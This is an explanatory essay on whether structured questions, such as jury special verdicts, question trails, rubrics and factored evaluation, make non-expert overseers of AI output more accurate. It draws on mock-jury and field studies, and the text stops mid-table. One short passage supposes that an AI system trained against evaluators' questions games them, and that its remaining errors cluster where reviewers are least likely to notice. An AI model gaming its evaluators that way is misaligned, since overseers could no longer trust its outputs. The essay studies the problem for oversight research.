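# Do structured questions make non-expert overseers more accurate? Evidence from juries and AI evaluation

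## How a list of questions differs from one overall verdict

Someone judging a complicated piece of work can look over the whole thing and give one verdict, such as "guilty" or "acceptable", or answer a list of smaller questions that together determine the verdict. Courts use both methods with juries, and AI developers use both to check what their systems produce. Whether the list makes the judgment more accurate is an empirical question, and it matters most when the judge knows less about the work than whoever did it.

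The overseers of AI systems are increasingly non-experts. An overseer is a person, or sometimes a second model, who judges whether an AI system's output is acceptable. A non-expert overseer could not do the work unaided, or could not fully check it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal AI model, covering 372 problems. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them for errors less than 24 hours later. The manuscripts span seventeen branches of mathematics, and no single reader is an expert in all of them. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that output on this scale guarantees that people, whose attention is limited, will be unable to keep up with sorting good results from bad. They are hostile to the whole enterprise and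 call the release industrial pollution, but their point about attention holds even if one doubts their larger thesis that a theorem earns belief only after a community of people has read and absorbed it.

Mathematics is also a favourable case, because experts agree on what counts as a correct proof. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) contrast such "crisp" tasks with "fuzzy" ones, which lack clear criteria and on which reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as whether a photograph contains a bus. The troublesome ones are those on which people make systematic errors. The paper's main example is deciding whether a body of safety research shows that a new AI system is safe. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI on work they could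 not judge unaided, and one of the field's main ideas is to split the judgment into easier pieces.

### The forms a judgment can take

A holistic judgment is one overall verdict with no separate answers about the parts. When a jury makes one, it is called a general verdict. According to Burd and Hans's *Reasoned Verdicts* (2018), jurors in most US criminal trials hear the evidence and the judge's instructions on the law, deliberate in private with few rules about how to do so, and return a verdict of "guilty" or "not guilty" without being asked for reasons.

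The alternatives all use sub-questions, which are smaller questions whose answers should bear on the overall verdict. In a special verdict, the jury answers only factual questions, and the judge derives the outcome from the answers. In a general verdict with written questions, the jury answers factual questions and also gives its own conclusion. Descriptions of this second form differ on the order. Burd and Hans describe jurors reaching the verdict first and then answering the questions, while *Diverging Decisions?* (2025), an experimental study of verdict forms, puts the questions first. The order could matter a good deal, because a juror who has already settled on "liable" may answer the questions to match.

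A question trail is a written, ordered list of factual questions that jurors answer to reach their own verdict. It is called a route to verdict in England and Wales, and a decision tree or flow-chart elsewhere. Comiskey (2016), in *Tempest in a Teapot*, describes a Canadian model for first-degree murder. The first question is whether the defendant caused the victim's death, and an arrow from "no" leads to a box marked "Not Guilty". If the answer is "yes", jurors decide whether the defendant caused the death unlawfully, and then whether the defendant had the state of mind required for murder. A "no" at that point means manslaughter. The last question, whether the murder was planned and deliberate, separates first-degree from second-degree murder. The judge has to explain in spoken instructions what state of mind murder requires, because the page only includes a reminder that jurors must decide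 whether the defendant had it.

Two more forms come from the evaluation of AI. A rubric is a list of criteria, often with weights, that someone uses to mark an output. Factored evaluation gives each judge only one step of an argument, so nobody needs to understand all of it. Both need a combination rule to turn the separate answers into a verdict. The strictest common choice is the weakest-link rule, which rejects the whole if any one part fails.

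Four features tell these forms apart.

| Form | Who writes the questions? | Does the answerer see the whole case? | Does the answerer know what each answer leads to? | Who derives the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General verdict | Nobody; there is only the overall question | Yes | Yes, the answer is the outcome | The jury |
| General verdict with written questions | The judge | Yes | Largely, since the jury also gives the verdict | The jury, subject to the judge's check for conflicts |
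| Special verdict | The judge | Yes | In principle no; in practice often yes | The judge |
| Question trail | The judge | Yes | Yes, the page shows it | The jury |
| Rubric | A developer, an expert or a model | Usually | It varies | A formula, or the marker |
| Factored evaluation | Whoever splits up the argument | No | Usually not | A combination rule |

The labels are less consistent in the literature than in the table. Sood (2023), in *Reaching a Verdict*, uses "special verdict" for a form on which criminal jurors confirm each element of the crime and then reach their own conclusion. By the stricter definition, this form is closer to a question trail, because the jury, not the judge, derives the outcome. A finding about "special verdicts" may therefore concern either procedure, depending on how the writer uses the term.

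### One lawsuit and one summary

*Diverging Decisions?* illustrates the differences with a defamation case. A woman had worked as a maid for two years when her employer implied that she had stolen an expensive piece of jewelry. The jewelry later turned up in his home. She sued, alleging that he had repeated the accusation to the manager of a country club where she was seeking work.

Under a general verdict a juror decides whether the employer is liable and, if so, for how much. The special verdict in the study replaced the question of liability with four others:

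- Did the plaintiff prove that the defendant made a defamatory statement about her?
- Did she prove that the statement injured her?
- Did she prove that he acted with malice, or with reckless disregard for her interests?
- Did the defendant prove that the statement was true?

The standard throughout was a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. The maid wins only if the jurors answer yes, yes, yes, no. The list also keeps track of the burden of proof, which switches sides at the fourth question. Jurors giving a general verdict have to remember that switch themselves. To turn the list into a question trail, the judge would add a line after each question ("if no, your verdict is for the defendant") and let the jurors announce the result.

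One argument for the special verdict is that jurors who don't know what their answers lead to cannot slant them toward the result they want. A juror who feels sorry for the maid has a reason to find malice if he knows that "no malice" leaves her with nothing. But real forms tend to reveal what the answers lead to. The form in the study told participants which answers meant that they should award damages. California's model form for trade libel (a false statement that harms a business), in the state's collection of civil jury instructions (CACI, 2015), tells jurors who answer "no" at a key step to stop and sign, so most people could guess who has lost. The form that the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) docketed in a defamation suit between a Ms. Pete and a Ms. Cooper has similar instructions to skip ahead. It also asks whether Ms. Pete should receive compensatory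 damages, which is closer to a verdict than to a finding of fact.

Now take an invented AI case. A system reads the forty-page report of a drug trial and writes a one-page summary for a hospital manager who has no training in statistics. The holistic question is whether the summary is good enough to rely on. Four sub-questions might replace it:

- Does every figure in the summary match a figure in the report?
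- Does the summary mention every serious side effect that the report lists?
- Does it limit its claims to the kind of patients who took part?
- Does the trial's main result support the summary's conclusion?

The manager could answer all four questions with both documents open, and the developer could then apply a rule to accept or reject the summary, as a judge does with a jury's special verdict. A rubric might give the first question 40 points and the others 20 each, with a pass mark of 75. Under factored evaluation, four people would each get one question and only the passages needed to answer it, so the person matching figures might never learn what the drug is for.

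If the summary leaves out a serious side effect but is otherwise fine, it passes the rubric with a score of 80 but fails under a weakest-link rule, even though the overseers' answers are the same. The four questions also differ in difficulty. Matching figures takes patience, but the last question requires some understanding of what a trial can prove, and this manager may find it nearly as hard as the original question.

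### Why courts and AI researchers turned to such questions

US Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 49, which dates from 1938, lets federal judges in civil cases ask jurors for either a special verdict or a general verdict with written questions. The U.S. Court of International Trade's *Rule 49. Special Verdict; General Verdict and Questions* sets out the same two forms for that court. For a special verdict, the court may submit questions that jurors can answer briefly, and must give them enough explanation to make each finding. If it also asks for a general verdict, it must explain enough for them to reach that verdict too. The rule provides remedies for conflicting answers. If the questions omit an issue and a party does not ask for it to be included, that party gives up the right to have the jury decide it, and the judge may decide it instead.

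Accuracy was only one of the motives for giving juries specific questions. Burd and Hans report that written answers should give the court some insight into what jurors understood, and that special verdict forms should help jurors identify and organise the key factual issues. In Europe, the push came largely from the demand for reasons for verdicts. A Belgian jury answered thirty-two yes-or-no questions when it convicted a man named Taxquet over the murder of a government official, but only four of them concerned him. The European Court of Human Rights found in 2009 that his trial had been unfair because he could not tell from the answers why the jury had convicted him, and its Grand Chamber upheld the decision the next year.

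The other motive was to lighten the load on jurors. Comiskey points out that working memory holds seven items at most, and often as few as four, while a judge may read out the law for hours. Jurors sometimes make their own aids. At the fraud trial of Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of a blood-testing company, jurors sat for eighteen weeks, heard more than thirty witnesses and received nearly forty pages of instructions. Sood recounts that they had a court official photocopy one juror's handmade worksheet, which listed the criteria for conviction on each count.

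American criminal courts have nevertheless resisted special verdicts. A true special verdict leaves the final decision to the judge, which appears to violate the defendant's right to a jury. Courts have also worried that a chain of questions might push jurors to convict when they otherwise would not have. The complaint is an old one in civil cases too. Justices Black and Douglas, objecting to Rule 49, called such verdicts "another means utilized by courts to weaken the constitutional power of juries". This objection is about who should hold power, so even a form that produced perfectly accurate verdicts would not answer it.

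AI researchers had a different problem. Training a system requires someone to score its attempts, and for some tasks nobody can. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gave an early account of how decomposition might help. Its examples of tasks "beyond human scale" include making economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. In its method, iterated amplification, a person with a hard question asks copies of an AI system a series of useful sub-questions, then decides how to answer the original question. At first the system answers at random and the person does all the work. The system then trains to predict the answers that this team of person and copies produces, so each copy becomes a better assistant and the next team is stronger. As in factored evaluation, the person only has to take in small parts of the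 problem as needed.

The experiments used puzzles that divide neatly into smaller questions. In one, a rule shuffles 64 items, and the system must say where an item ends up after the rule has run up to 64 times. To find the position after 64 steps, one can ask for the position after 32, and then ask where an item starting there will be after 32 more. The system learned such tasks almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. But a hand-written program, rather than a person, chose the sub-questions and combined the results. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks.

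In court, an expert writes the questions and laypeople answer them. Iterated amplification nearly reverses these roles, since the person writes the questions and draws the conclusion while the machine answers. Rubrics and factored evaluation are closer to the jury when a non-expert does the marking, so evidence from juries is relevant to them.

### The argument in five premises

The claim that structured questions make non-expert overseers more accurate needs all of the following to hold, at least roughly.

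1. Overseers answer the sub-questions more accurately than they answer the whole question. The hospital manager may be good at matching figures and poor at judging whether a result supports a conclusion. If so, the list has moved the difficulty into one line without reducing it.

2. The answers fit together. A jury might find that the employer made no defamatory statement and also that the statement injured the maid. Both findings cannot be right, and no rule for deriving the outcome can tell which one to trust.

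3. The combination rule preserves the accuracy of the answers. Good answers do not guarantee this. If an overseer gets each of four questions right nine times in ten, and the errors are independent, all four are right only about 66% of the time, so a weakest-link rule would reject about a third of the perfectly good summaries. When the errors are not independent the sum changes, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight methods have no good way to combine evidence whose errors are correlated.

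4. The questions cover what matters. A summary could pass all four tests and omit that the manufacturer stopped the trial early. An overseer giving a holistic judgment might at least have noticed something odd. Rule 49 lets a judge step in when a question is missing, but a fixed marking formula has no such provision.

5. All this still holds when the judged system has been trained against the questions. A system that earns reward for mentioning every side effect may learn to mention them in words that no patient would understand.

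"More accurate" here means better at telling good cases from bad ones, which researchers call discrimination. A form that only makes people say "no" more often will catch more bad summaries but also reject more good ones, and it can look like an improvement to someone who counts only the bad summaries caught.

Juries can supply evidence on the first four premises but much less on the fifth. Trial lawyers shape their arguments to the questions on the form, but only one case at a time and with an opposing lawyer present. Training can adjust an AI system over a great many attempts toward whatever its evaluators approve. Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors that survive this process to be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

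## Do question lists help jurors understand and apply the law?

Most research on question lists in court measures how much jurors take in of the judge's instructions on the law (called directions in England), not whether their verdicts become more accurate. Researchers give a question list to some jurors and not to others, then compare their scores on a test of the instructions. Nearly all the participants are mock jurors, who watch or read about a staged trial and know that their verdicts won't send anyone to prison.

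"Understanding the law" can mean at least three things, and a list may help with one and not the others. Under English law, a jury considering self-defence must decide two questions, whether the defendant believed he needed to defend himself and whether he used reasonable force. A juror may remember these questions well enough to recite them (recall) or pick them out from several on a page (recognition). Paraphrasing them is a little harder. Applying them is harder still, as when a juror must decide whether self-defence covers a householder who hits a burglar already running for the gate.

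Of the three, application is the closest to an overseer's job. An overseer can keep the criteria on the desk, so forgetting them matters little. But the hospital manager can reread "Does the trial's main result support the summary's conclusion?" many times and still not know whether the summary passes. Ormerod, who co-wrote the manuals that English judges use, makes the same point about juries in the 2022 lecture *The Evolution of Jury Direction Manuals*. Jurors may think they have understood, but "the litmus test is in application".

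Many experiments measured something easier than understanding and applying the law. Several used true/false items, which a juror can get half right on average by guessing. Baguley, Masser and McKimmie (2020), in *Re-evaluating how to measure jurors' comprehension and application of jury instructions*, argue that existing tests make it difficult to know how well jurors comprehend their instructions.

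### What jurors understand without a list

The best-known English figures come from a study that Cheryl Thomas of University College London published in 2010. It involved 797 jurors at courts in Blackfriars, Nottingham and Winchester. Comiskey reports that more than half thought the judge's directions were easy to understand, but only 31% fully understood them. Among jurors who also received a written summary, 48% did.

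"Fully understood" overstates what Thomas measured. Jurors had to identify the two self-defence questions above, which tested their memory, but they did not have to apply the questions to a new case. The sample was also smaller than the headline number. *Methods of conveying information to jurors*, the Scottish Government's review of the international evidence, reports that the comparison included only the 243 jurors at Winchester, who watched an hour-long filmed trial and deliberated for up to twenty minutes. Comiskey adds that the written material may have included a route to verdict, the English version of a question trail, so it is hard to tell which part of the material helped.

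Even so, more than half of the jurors with a written summary could not name two short questions. Jurors were also poor judges of their own understanding. This matters for every study that asks people whether they found a list useful, because they nearly always say they did.

Other countries' results are not much better. In a 2017 analysis quoted in Palo Alto University's *Finding a Balance Between Simple and Complex is Key for Jury Instructions*, Baguley, McKimmie and Masser put mock jurors' typical understanding of standard instructions at 50% to 70%. They also examined the usual remedies, including plainer language, written copies and decision aids such as question lists. Each remedy sometimes improved comprehension, but usually by a limited amount, and comprehension remained low overall.

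### Experiments with mock jurors

James Ogloff's 1998 Canadian experiment was one of the largest tests of a question list, and it found no benefit. He showed 545 adults in British Columbia a two-and-a-half-hour film of a trial for attempted murder and aggravated assault. They deliberated for up to two hours and then took a comprehension test. Jurors who had a decision tree did no better than jurors who had only heard the judge's instructions. When Ogloff and another researcher watched recordings of the deliberations, they saw that few of the juries were using the tree, which he had not anticipated. The experiment is therefore rather good evidence about the effect of simply giving jurors a list, but weak evidence about whether working through one helps them.

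Michael Dann, Valerie Hans and David Kaye ran into the same trouble in a 2004 study of scientific evidence. They formed 60 eight-person juries from people attending court for jury duty in Delaware, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Can Jury Trial Innovations Improve Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence?* (2005). The jurors watched a robbery trial in which two hairs from a sweatshirt matched the defendant's mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit only from their mothers. Some juries got a checklist of questions, starting with whether the robber had probably worn the sweatshirt, then whether the FBI had matched the samples correctly, and ending with how likely it was that the hairs were the defendant's.

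After deliberating, jurors with the checklist did not understand the DNA evidence significantly better than jurors with no aids, meaning that any difference could plausibly be due to chance. Jurors with the checklist did do better on an expanded test than all the jurors without one taken together, and jurors who said they had used it did better than those who had not. But more diligent jurors may be more likely both to use a checklist and to understand DNA. It is also unclear how much jurors used it, since 85% of those with the checklist said they had reviewed it, but only seven of the twenty juries referred to it in the recordings. Two juries tried to work through the questions and gave up about halfway.

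The checklist itself may be partly to blame. One question asked whether the FBI had correctly calculated how common the DNA sequence was, which the two experts disagreed about. The prosecution expert estimated that six local men could have left the hairs, and the defence expert estimated 57. The question would not have helped a juror who could not follow their dispute.

Two Australian experiments tested memory of the law separately from the ability to apply it, and their results conflict. In the earlier one, *Using a flow-chart to improve comprehension of jury instructions* (Semmler and Brewer, 2002), 234 mock jurors listened to a short summary of a self-defence case and to instructions in one of eight formats. They then described the main elements of self-defence and judged whether it applied. Those who had a flow-chart as well as the judge's spoken instruction gave descriptions 11% better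 than those who had only heard the judge. They also scored highest at applying the law to new scenarios, but not by a significant margin. With only about 29 people per format, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Ede and Goodman-Delahunty found the reverse in 2013. Their 183 mock jurors watched an hour-long acted trial of a mother accused of killing one of her triplets. Some received a question trail, some the judge's directions in writing, and the rest neither. The written directions helped with simple questions, which mostly tested memory, but made no significant difference to complex ones. The question trail significantly improved answers to the complex questions but made little difference to the simple ones. This is the most encouraging mock-jury result for the idea that a list helps people apply the law as well as remember it. However, the jurors did not deliberate,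 and the researchers worried that guessing had inflated scores on their true/false test.

Larger gains appeared when researchers combined a list with other aids. *Improving comprehension of jury instructions with audio‐visual presentation* (Brewer, Harvey and Semmler, 2004) tested a flow-chart together with computer animations of the instructions on self-defence. Comprehension rose by 40% among ordinary adults and by less among law students, which closed the gap between the two groups. Non-expert overseers need aids that bring novices up to the level of trained people, but it is unclear how much of this gain came from the flow-chart and how much from the animations. The Scottish Government's review describes a similar problem with four experiments by Kelly in Tasmania. Jurors who received a verdict flow-chart scored higher on both abstract and applied questions, but they also received a transcript,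 written directions and a chronology of events.

Plainer instructions can also help jurors more than a question list does. Wiener, Rogers and colleagues (2004), in *Guided jury discretion in capital murder cases*, studied the instructions that Missouri gives to jurors who must choose between a death sentence and life in prison. In the experiment that included a decision tree, 665 participants watched a filmed trial and sentencing hearing and then deliberated. Jurors with the tree scored 6% higher than jurors with the standard instructions, while jurors who heard the instructions in plainer words scored 15% higher. Comiskey treats the 6% as statistically insignificant, but the Scottish review calls the tree's effect significant. Unlike the tree, the plainer instructions explained what a "mitigating factor" was (roughly, a reason for leniency). Comiskey also objects that jurors got the tree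 alone, although a real judge would always explain the law aloud as well.

Two experiments from 2014 were less encouraging. Essex and Goodman-Delahunty recruited 236 people at a Sydney court who had come for jury service but were not placed on a trial. The participants watched a 45-minute trial of a grandfather accused of sexually assaulting his granddaughter, and the question trail did not improve their scores. McKay, Nolan and Smithson (2014), in *Effectiveness of Question Trails as Jury Decision Aids*, gave 92 mock jurors written cases of aggravated robbery, kidnapping and indecent assault, asked them to justify their verdicts in writing, and graded the justifications. The question trail significantly improved the justifications only in the robbery case.

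*Asking the Right Questions* (Spivak, Ogloff and Clough, 2019) reports the largest experiment, which tested 1,007 adults whom courts in Victoria, Australia, had called for jury service. Participants sat through a one-day simulated trial in groups of ten to twelve and received standard instructions, plain-language instructions, a checklist or "fact-based" instructions. The fact-based instructions were a question trail, which works the law into written questions about the facts of the case.

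Before deliberation, jurors given any of the three alternatives scored higher on paraphrase than jurors given the standard instructions. When applying the law, jurors with the fact-based questions did significantly better than everyone else on true/false items, but not on multiple-choice items. After deliberation, they did better on multiple choice too. *Asking the right questions* (Spivak, 2017), a thesis on the same experiment, describes this last test as opportunistic because only a limited number of participants took it, when time allowed. The most striking result, that fact-based questions and group discussion work especially well together, therefore has the weakest support.

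### Jurors in real trials

Simulated trials are short, and the jurors know their verdict has no consequences. In *The Impact of Fact‐Based Instructions on Juror Application of the Law*, Spivak, Ogloff and colleagues (2020) instead tested 287 jurors from 45 real trials in New Zealand, where judges had given fact-based instructions, and 176 jurors from 41 real trials in Australia, where judges had given standard ones.

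The jurors picked out the correct statement of a legal concept (recognition), explained concepts in their own words (which the researchers counted as recall), and applied concepts to short scenarios with one clear legal answer (application). The New Zealanders were significantly better at application, but the two groups did not differ significantly on recognition or recall.

This matches what Ede and Goodman-Delahunty had found with mock jurors, and it is the pattern we would want in an overseer. But the researchers did not randomly assign judges to one method or the other. Victoria University of Wellington's *Verdict on jury reforms* quotes Yvette Tinsley, one of the researchers, as saying that a New Zealand district court trial without such written guidance would now be rare. Comparing jurors with and without question trails therefore meant comparing two countries, and other differences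 between their courts could have produced the gap. For example, judges may sum up differently. The jurors who agreed to take part may also have differed, since the researchers tested an average of about six per trial in New Zealand and about four in Australia.

The researchers adjusted for several of the obvious differences: trial length, the word count and readability of the instructions, and jurors' self-reported education. Adjusting for word count and readability is demanding, because brevity and clarity are supposed to be part of a question trail's appeal. Any advantage that remains after this adjustment probably comes from something besides brevity.

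The equal scores on recall and recognition also make it less likely that the New Zealanders were simply cleverer or more attentive, because they should then have done better on those tasks as well as on application. The scores don't rule out that New Zealand judges also habitually tie the law to the evidence when they speak, which could improve application even if nobody looked at the written list.

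The field study compared jurors from different countries, so differences between the countries could have affected its result. Everyone in the Victorian simulation came from the same place, but the stakes were artificial. Participants given fact-based questions applied the law better in both studies, and this finding is more credible because the studies have different main weaknesses. Both measured application with test scenarios, though, and the field study's scenarios were legally clear-cut, while the cases that go to trial often are not. Using the same 86 trials, Trood, Spivak and Ogloff found that jurors with fact-based instructions rated their own understanding higher, but that juries agreed with judges no more often.

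### What might explain the pattern

The experiments differ in so many ways that their results are easiest to compare side by side.

| Study | Participants and setting | Comparison group | Result for the question list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ogloff (1998) | 545 adults, filmed trial, deliberation | Spoken instructions only | No gain; few juries used it |
| Semmler and Brewer | 234 adults, case summary, no deliberation | Spoken instructions only | Better definitions; no significant gain in application |
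| Brewer and colleagues | Ordinary adults and law students | No aid | Large gain, but only together with animation |
| Dann, Hans and Kaye (2004) | 480 people on jury duty, filmed trial, deliberation | No aids | No significant gain |
| Wiener and colleagues | 665 adults, filmed capital case, deliberation | Standard instructions | 6% gain, of disputed significance; plain wording gained 15% |
| Kelly | Students and people from a jury pool, filmed trial | Spoken instructions only | Gains, but as part of a package |
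| Ede and Goodman-Delahunty (2013) | 183 adults, filmed trial, no deliberation | No aid; written directions | Gain on complex questions, not on simple ones |
| Essex and Goodman-Delahunty (2014) | 236 people called for jury service, filmed trial | Spoken instructions only | No gain |
| McKay and colleagues | 92 adults, written cases, no deliberation | Instructions without a list | Gain for one offence of three |
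| Spivak and colleagues, simulation | 1,007 people called for jury service, one-day trial | Standard, plain-language and checklist instructions | Gain on some application tests |
| Spivak and colleagues, field study | 463 jurors from 86 real trials | Standard instructions, in another country | Gain in application; none in recall or recognition |

One possible explanation for the different results is the complexity of the case. The Sydney trial had one charge and no defence evidence, and it tested only one legal concept, reasonable doubt. Scores were high in every group, so a list had little room to improve them. Ede and Goodman-Delahunty's gains were on the harder questions. McKay and colleagues suggested that lists may help more with technical or property offences, because jurors fall back on common-sense ideas of justice when the crime is against a person. That is a reasonable guess, but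 it rests on only three scenarios. A proper test would give the same list to jurors in simple and complicated versions of one trial, and Comiskey calls for research along these lines.

Ede and Goodman-Delahunty attribute the link with complexity to cognitive load, the demand that a task makes on working memory. A question trail splits the instructions into manageable units, so a juror does not have to hold all of the law in mind while thinking about the evidence. The direct evidence for this explanation is poor. Their jurors rated the mental effort lower with a question trail, but the difference was not significant. McKay and colleagues tested whether question trails improve answers by reducing cognitive load, and did not find that they do. Their question trails did not make the task feel significantly easier, and for some offences they made jurors less confident. The study had only 92 participants,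 so it does not refute the explanation. The loss of confidence may not be a bad thing, since many of Thomas's jurors thought they understood directions that they did not.

Plain wording did better than the decision tree in Missouri, and in the Victorian simulation it improved paraphrasing, as the lists did. But the 2017 analysis by Baguley and two colleagues found no detectable effect from simpler language alone. They collected 121 instructions from 75 studies with 12,184 participants and checked whether jurors' verdicts moved in the direction each instruction implied. Instructions had more influence when they involved simpler legal concepts or had less surrounding material. The researchers took this as support for decision aids, which strip away the surrounding material. This support is indirect, because they could not code flow-charts and so left them out of the data.

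Putting instructions in writing does not seem to be enough either. The 2017 analysis found that written instructions had no benefit for application, and Ede and Goodman-Delahunty found a benefit only for the simple questions. Written instructions probably do help jurors correct one another's mistakes. The Scottish review compares two studies of recorded deliberations. In fifty real civil cases in Arizona, where every jury had written instructions, 79% of jurors' references to the law were accurate, and other jurors corrected about half of the errors. In an earlier mock-jury study without written instructions, around half of the statements about the law were wrong, and jurors corrected only 12% of those. The cases and methods differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. More recently, *Reading or Listening Between the Lines* (Grixoni and Demir, 2025) reported benefits from varying how jurors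 receive instructions.

The best-supported explanation for why question lists help jurors apply the law is that the questions already contain the facts of the case. Comiskey gives an early example from David Strawn, an American judge who retried an insurance dispute after the first jury failed to agree. He asked the second jury whether the plaintiff had proved that Donald Ervin Harris "died by an accidentally inflicted gun-shot wound". A juror can answer that without knowing what "accidental" means in insurance law. The Canadian decision tree for murder, by contrast, leaves jurors to decide how the evidence bears on the required state of mind. In England, a 2001 review by Lord Justice Auld recommended questions with little or no reference to the law. The judge would work out in advance which facts would make the defendant guilty, and the jury would decide whether those facts were true.

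In the Victorian simulation, the fact-based questions beat the checklist on true/false application items before deliberation, which is some evidence that tying questions to the facts helps more than a list alone. Clough, Spivak and colleagues (2018) argue in *The Judge as Cartographer and Guide* that fact-based instructions combine many of the features that should help, while other reforms have brought only modest improvements. If they are right, part of the gain comes from the judge doing some of the jurors' work. For AI oversight, that would mean a general list of criteria is less useful than questions an expert has written for the particular output, though such questions take far more work to write.

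Question lists may not help if jurors ignore them. Jurors ignored the list in Ogloff's experiment and mostly ignored it in Delaware. According to early reports from the Victorian simulation, some groups set the question trail aside because they could not see how it related to what the judge had said. The Scottish review concludes that judges should build their spoken directions around the list. That advice is sensible, although Ede and Goodman-Delahunty's jurors improved without such directions. Comiskey also points out that a jury may benefit from the list without ever mentioning it, if a glance at one page before deliberating is enough to make the issues clear.

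The review attributes the failures to poor design, perhaps too quickly. Every study without a positive result did have weaknesses, as the review notes, but so did the studies with positive results. Ede and Goodman-Delahunty's jurors never deliberated, and Kelly's received several aids at once. Ormerod is more cautious, and says there is no clear evidence on whether jurors in England find a route to verdict more helpful than other written directions.

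Unlike these courts, an AI developer can require an overseer to answer every question before accepting a verdict. That would prevent the neglect Ogloff saw on his recordings, but it would not help an overseer who has no good way to answer a question, like the Delaware jurors faced with two experts' calculations.

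## Do question lists make verdicts more correct, or only different?

Researchers could mark the comprehension tests because they had written the questions and knew the answers. They usually can't mark a jury's verdict the same way, because nobody can check whether the defendant committed the crime.

Researchers who study verdict forms therefore use substitutes for the truth, all of which can mislead. Some ask the trial judge what the verdict should have been. Some write a mock case with fairly balanced evidence and treat a lopsided result as a sign of bias. Others vary a detail that should be irrelevant, such as the plaintiff's race, and see whether the verdicts change.

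### Telling cases apart and saying no more often

Suppose that someone did know the truth about 100 lawsuits, and that the plaintiff deserved to win exactly 50 of them. A lenient procedure and a strict one might give these results:

| Procedure | Deserving plaintiffs who win | Undeserving plaintiffs who win | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 70 of 100 |
| Strict | 25 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 70 of 100 |

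Both procedures are 70% accurate. Under the lenient one, deserving plaintiffs win 80% of the time and undeserving ones 40%. Under the strict one, the figures are 50% and 10%. The gap is 40 percentage points either way, so by this simple measure the two procedures are equally good at telling deserving plaintiffs from undeserving ones. Some statistical measures would put the strict procedure slightly ahead because they place extra weight on getting an error rate close to zero. The main difference is that plaintiffs win more often under the lenient procedure. If a court switched from the lenient procedure to the strict one, 15 fewer undeserving plaintiffs would win, but so would 15 fewer deserving ones.

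The mix of cases can make either procedure look better. If the hospital manager applied both to 100 AI-written summaries, with the same error rates, and 80 of the summaries were good, the lenient procedure would judge 76 correctly and the strict one 58. If 20 were good, the lenient procedure would judge 64 correctly and the strict one 82. A test made up mostly of bad summaries will therefore make any procedure that rejects a lot of summaries look better.

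A hospital might still prefer the strict procedure, since approving a bad summary could do more harm than rejecting a good one. But it could probably make the manager similarly strict by telling them to reject anything doubtful. A question list takes work to write and answer, so the case for it is much stronger if it also helps the manager tell good summaries from bad ones.

A jury experiment in which every participant judges the same dispute can measure how often people say yes, but not how well they tell good claims from bad ones. To measure that, a researcher would need at least a strong and a weak version of the case, and would check whether the question list widened the gap between how often participants said yes to each.

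### Early studies of verdict forms

There is good reason to expect special verdicts to help, because they should rely on what juries do well. *Beyond “Guilty” or “Not Guilty”* (Nepveu, 2003) sums up the mock-trial research as showing that juries are good at facts but bad at law. Jurors make fewer errors about the facts than about other things, and are more likely to correct those errors when they deliberate. Deliberation tends to reinforce their errors about the judge's instructions.

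Wiggins and Breckler tested this form in 1990, in an experiment that *Diverging Decisions?* summarises. Participants watched a video of a defamation trial and gave either a general verdict on liability or a special verdict. The plaintiff won about equally often under both. Participants who gave special verdicts awarded higher compensatory damages, meant to make up for the plaintiff's losses.

The liability rates may have been similar because two effects cancelled each other out. The plaintiff made two claims of defamation, and Wiggins and Breckler suggested that the emphasis on several claims could have worked against the defendant while the number of questions worked against the plaintiff. The difference in damages is also hard to interpret, because nobody knows what the right sum was. Higher awards could mean that the special verdict made jurors consider the losses properly or made them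 too generous.

Heuer and Penrod surveyed jurors from real trials in 1994. Jurors who had used what the researchers called a special verdict form appreciated it, and were more confident than other jurors that they had reached a correct decision. The survey gives good reason to think jurors would welcome such forms, but little evidence about accuracy, because these jurors had no better way than anyone else to find out whether they had been right. Working through a list may make people feel thorough whether or not it improves their answers.

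### The maid's lawsuit

The most detailed recent evidence comes from two experiments in *Diverging Decisions?*, which used the defamation case of the maid and the missing jewelry. In the first, 267 participants read a short summary of the case and the judge's instructions, then decided the case alone. The researchers had recruited 412 people online but excluded those who failed more than one of three attention checks, such as a question about where the missing jewelry had turned up.

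The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four procedures. One group gave a general verdict, and another gave a special verdict by answering the four questions about the statement, the injury, malice and truth. The other two groups gave a general verdict and also wrote down the legal and factual support for each side, one before deciding and the other after.

Only 27 of the 71 people with the special verdict (38%) gave the combination of answers that made the employer liable, while about 76% of people in the other three groups combined found for the maid. After adjusting for participants' moods and their impressions of the parties, the researchers estimated that the odds of a win for the maid were about 13 times as high with a plain general verdict as with a special verdict. Writing reasons before or after deciding made little difference. The verdict form had no significant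 effect on people's confidence or on damages, although it did affect damages in Wiggins and Breckler's experiment.

The groups rated the two sides' cases about equally, so the special verdict changed the outcomes without making people think less of the maid's case.

The answers about malice suggest why. To win, the maid had to prove that her employer acted with malice or reckless disregard for her interests, and only 49% of people given the special verdict form thought she had. Because the researchers assigned the forms at random, people in the other groups should have had similar views, and only about half of them should have found for her. Yet about three quarters did. Many people giving general verdicts therefore seem to have skipped this legal requirement, which the special verdict form required people to address.

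The question itself may also have created the doubt. "Malice" and "reckless disregard" are legal terms, and someone unsure what they meant might have answered no to be safe. The maid also had to win on all four questions, so each one gave her another chance to lose. The experiment can't show whether the list made people apply the law or made them needlessly hard to satisfy.

### Adding deliberation

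The second experiment was closer to a real trial. Participants met over Zoom during the COVID-19 pandemic and listened to a 75-minute recording of lawyers' speeches and witness testimony while looking at photographs of the people involved. They recorded their own opinions and then deliberated in groups. After exclusions, the results included 220 jurors in 49 juries.

This time the researchers compared a general verdict with a special verdict that also required reasons. For each of the four questions, juries using the special verdict recorded how many members agreed with the answer, which evidence they had relied on and why they had found the point proved or unproved. These were the outcomes:

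| Verdict form | Liable | Not liable | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
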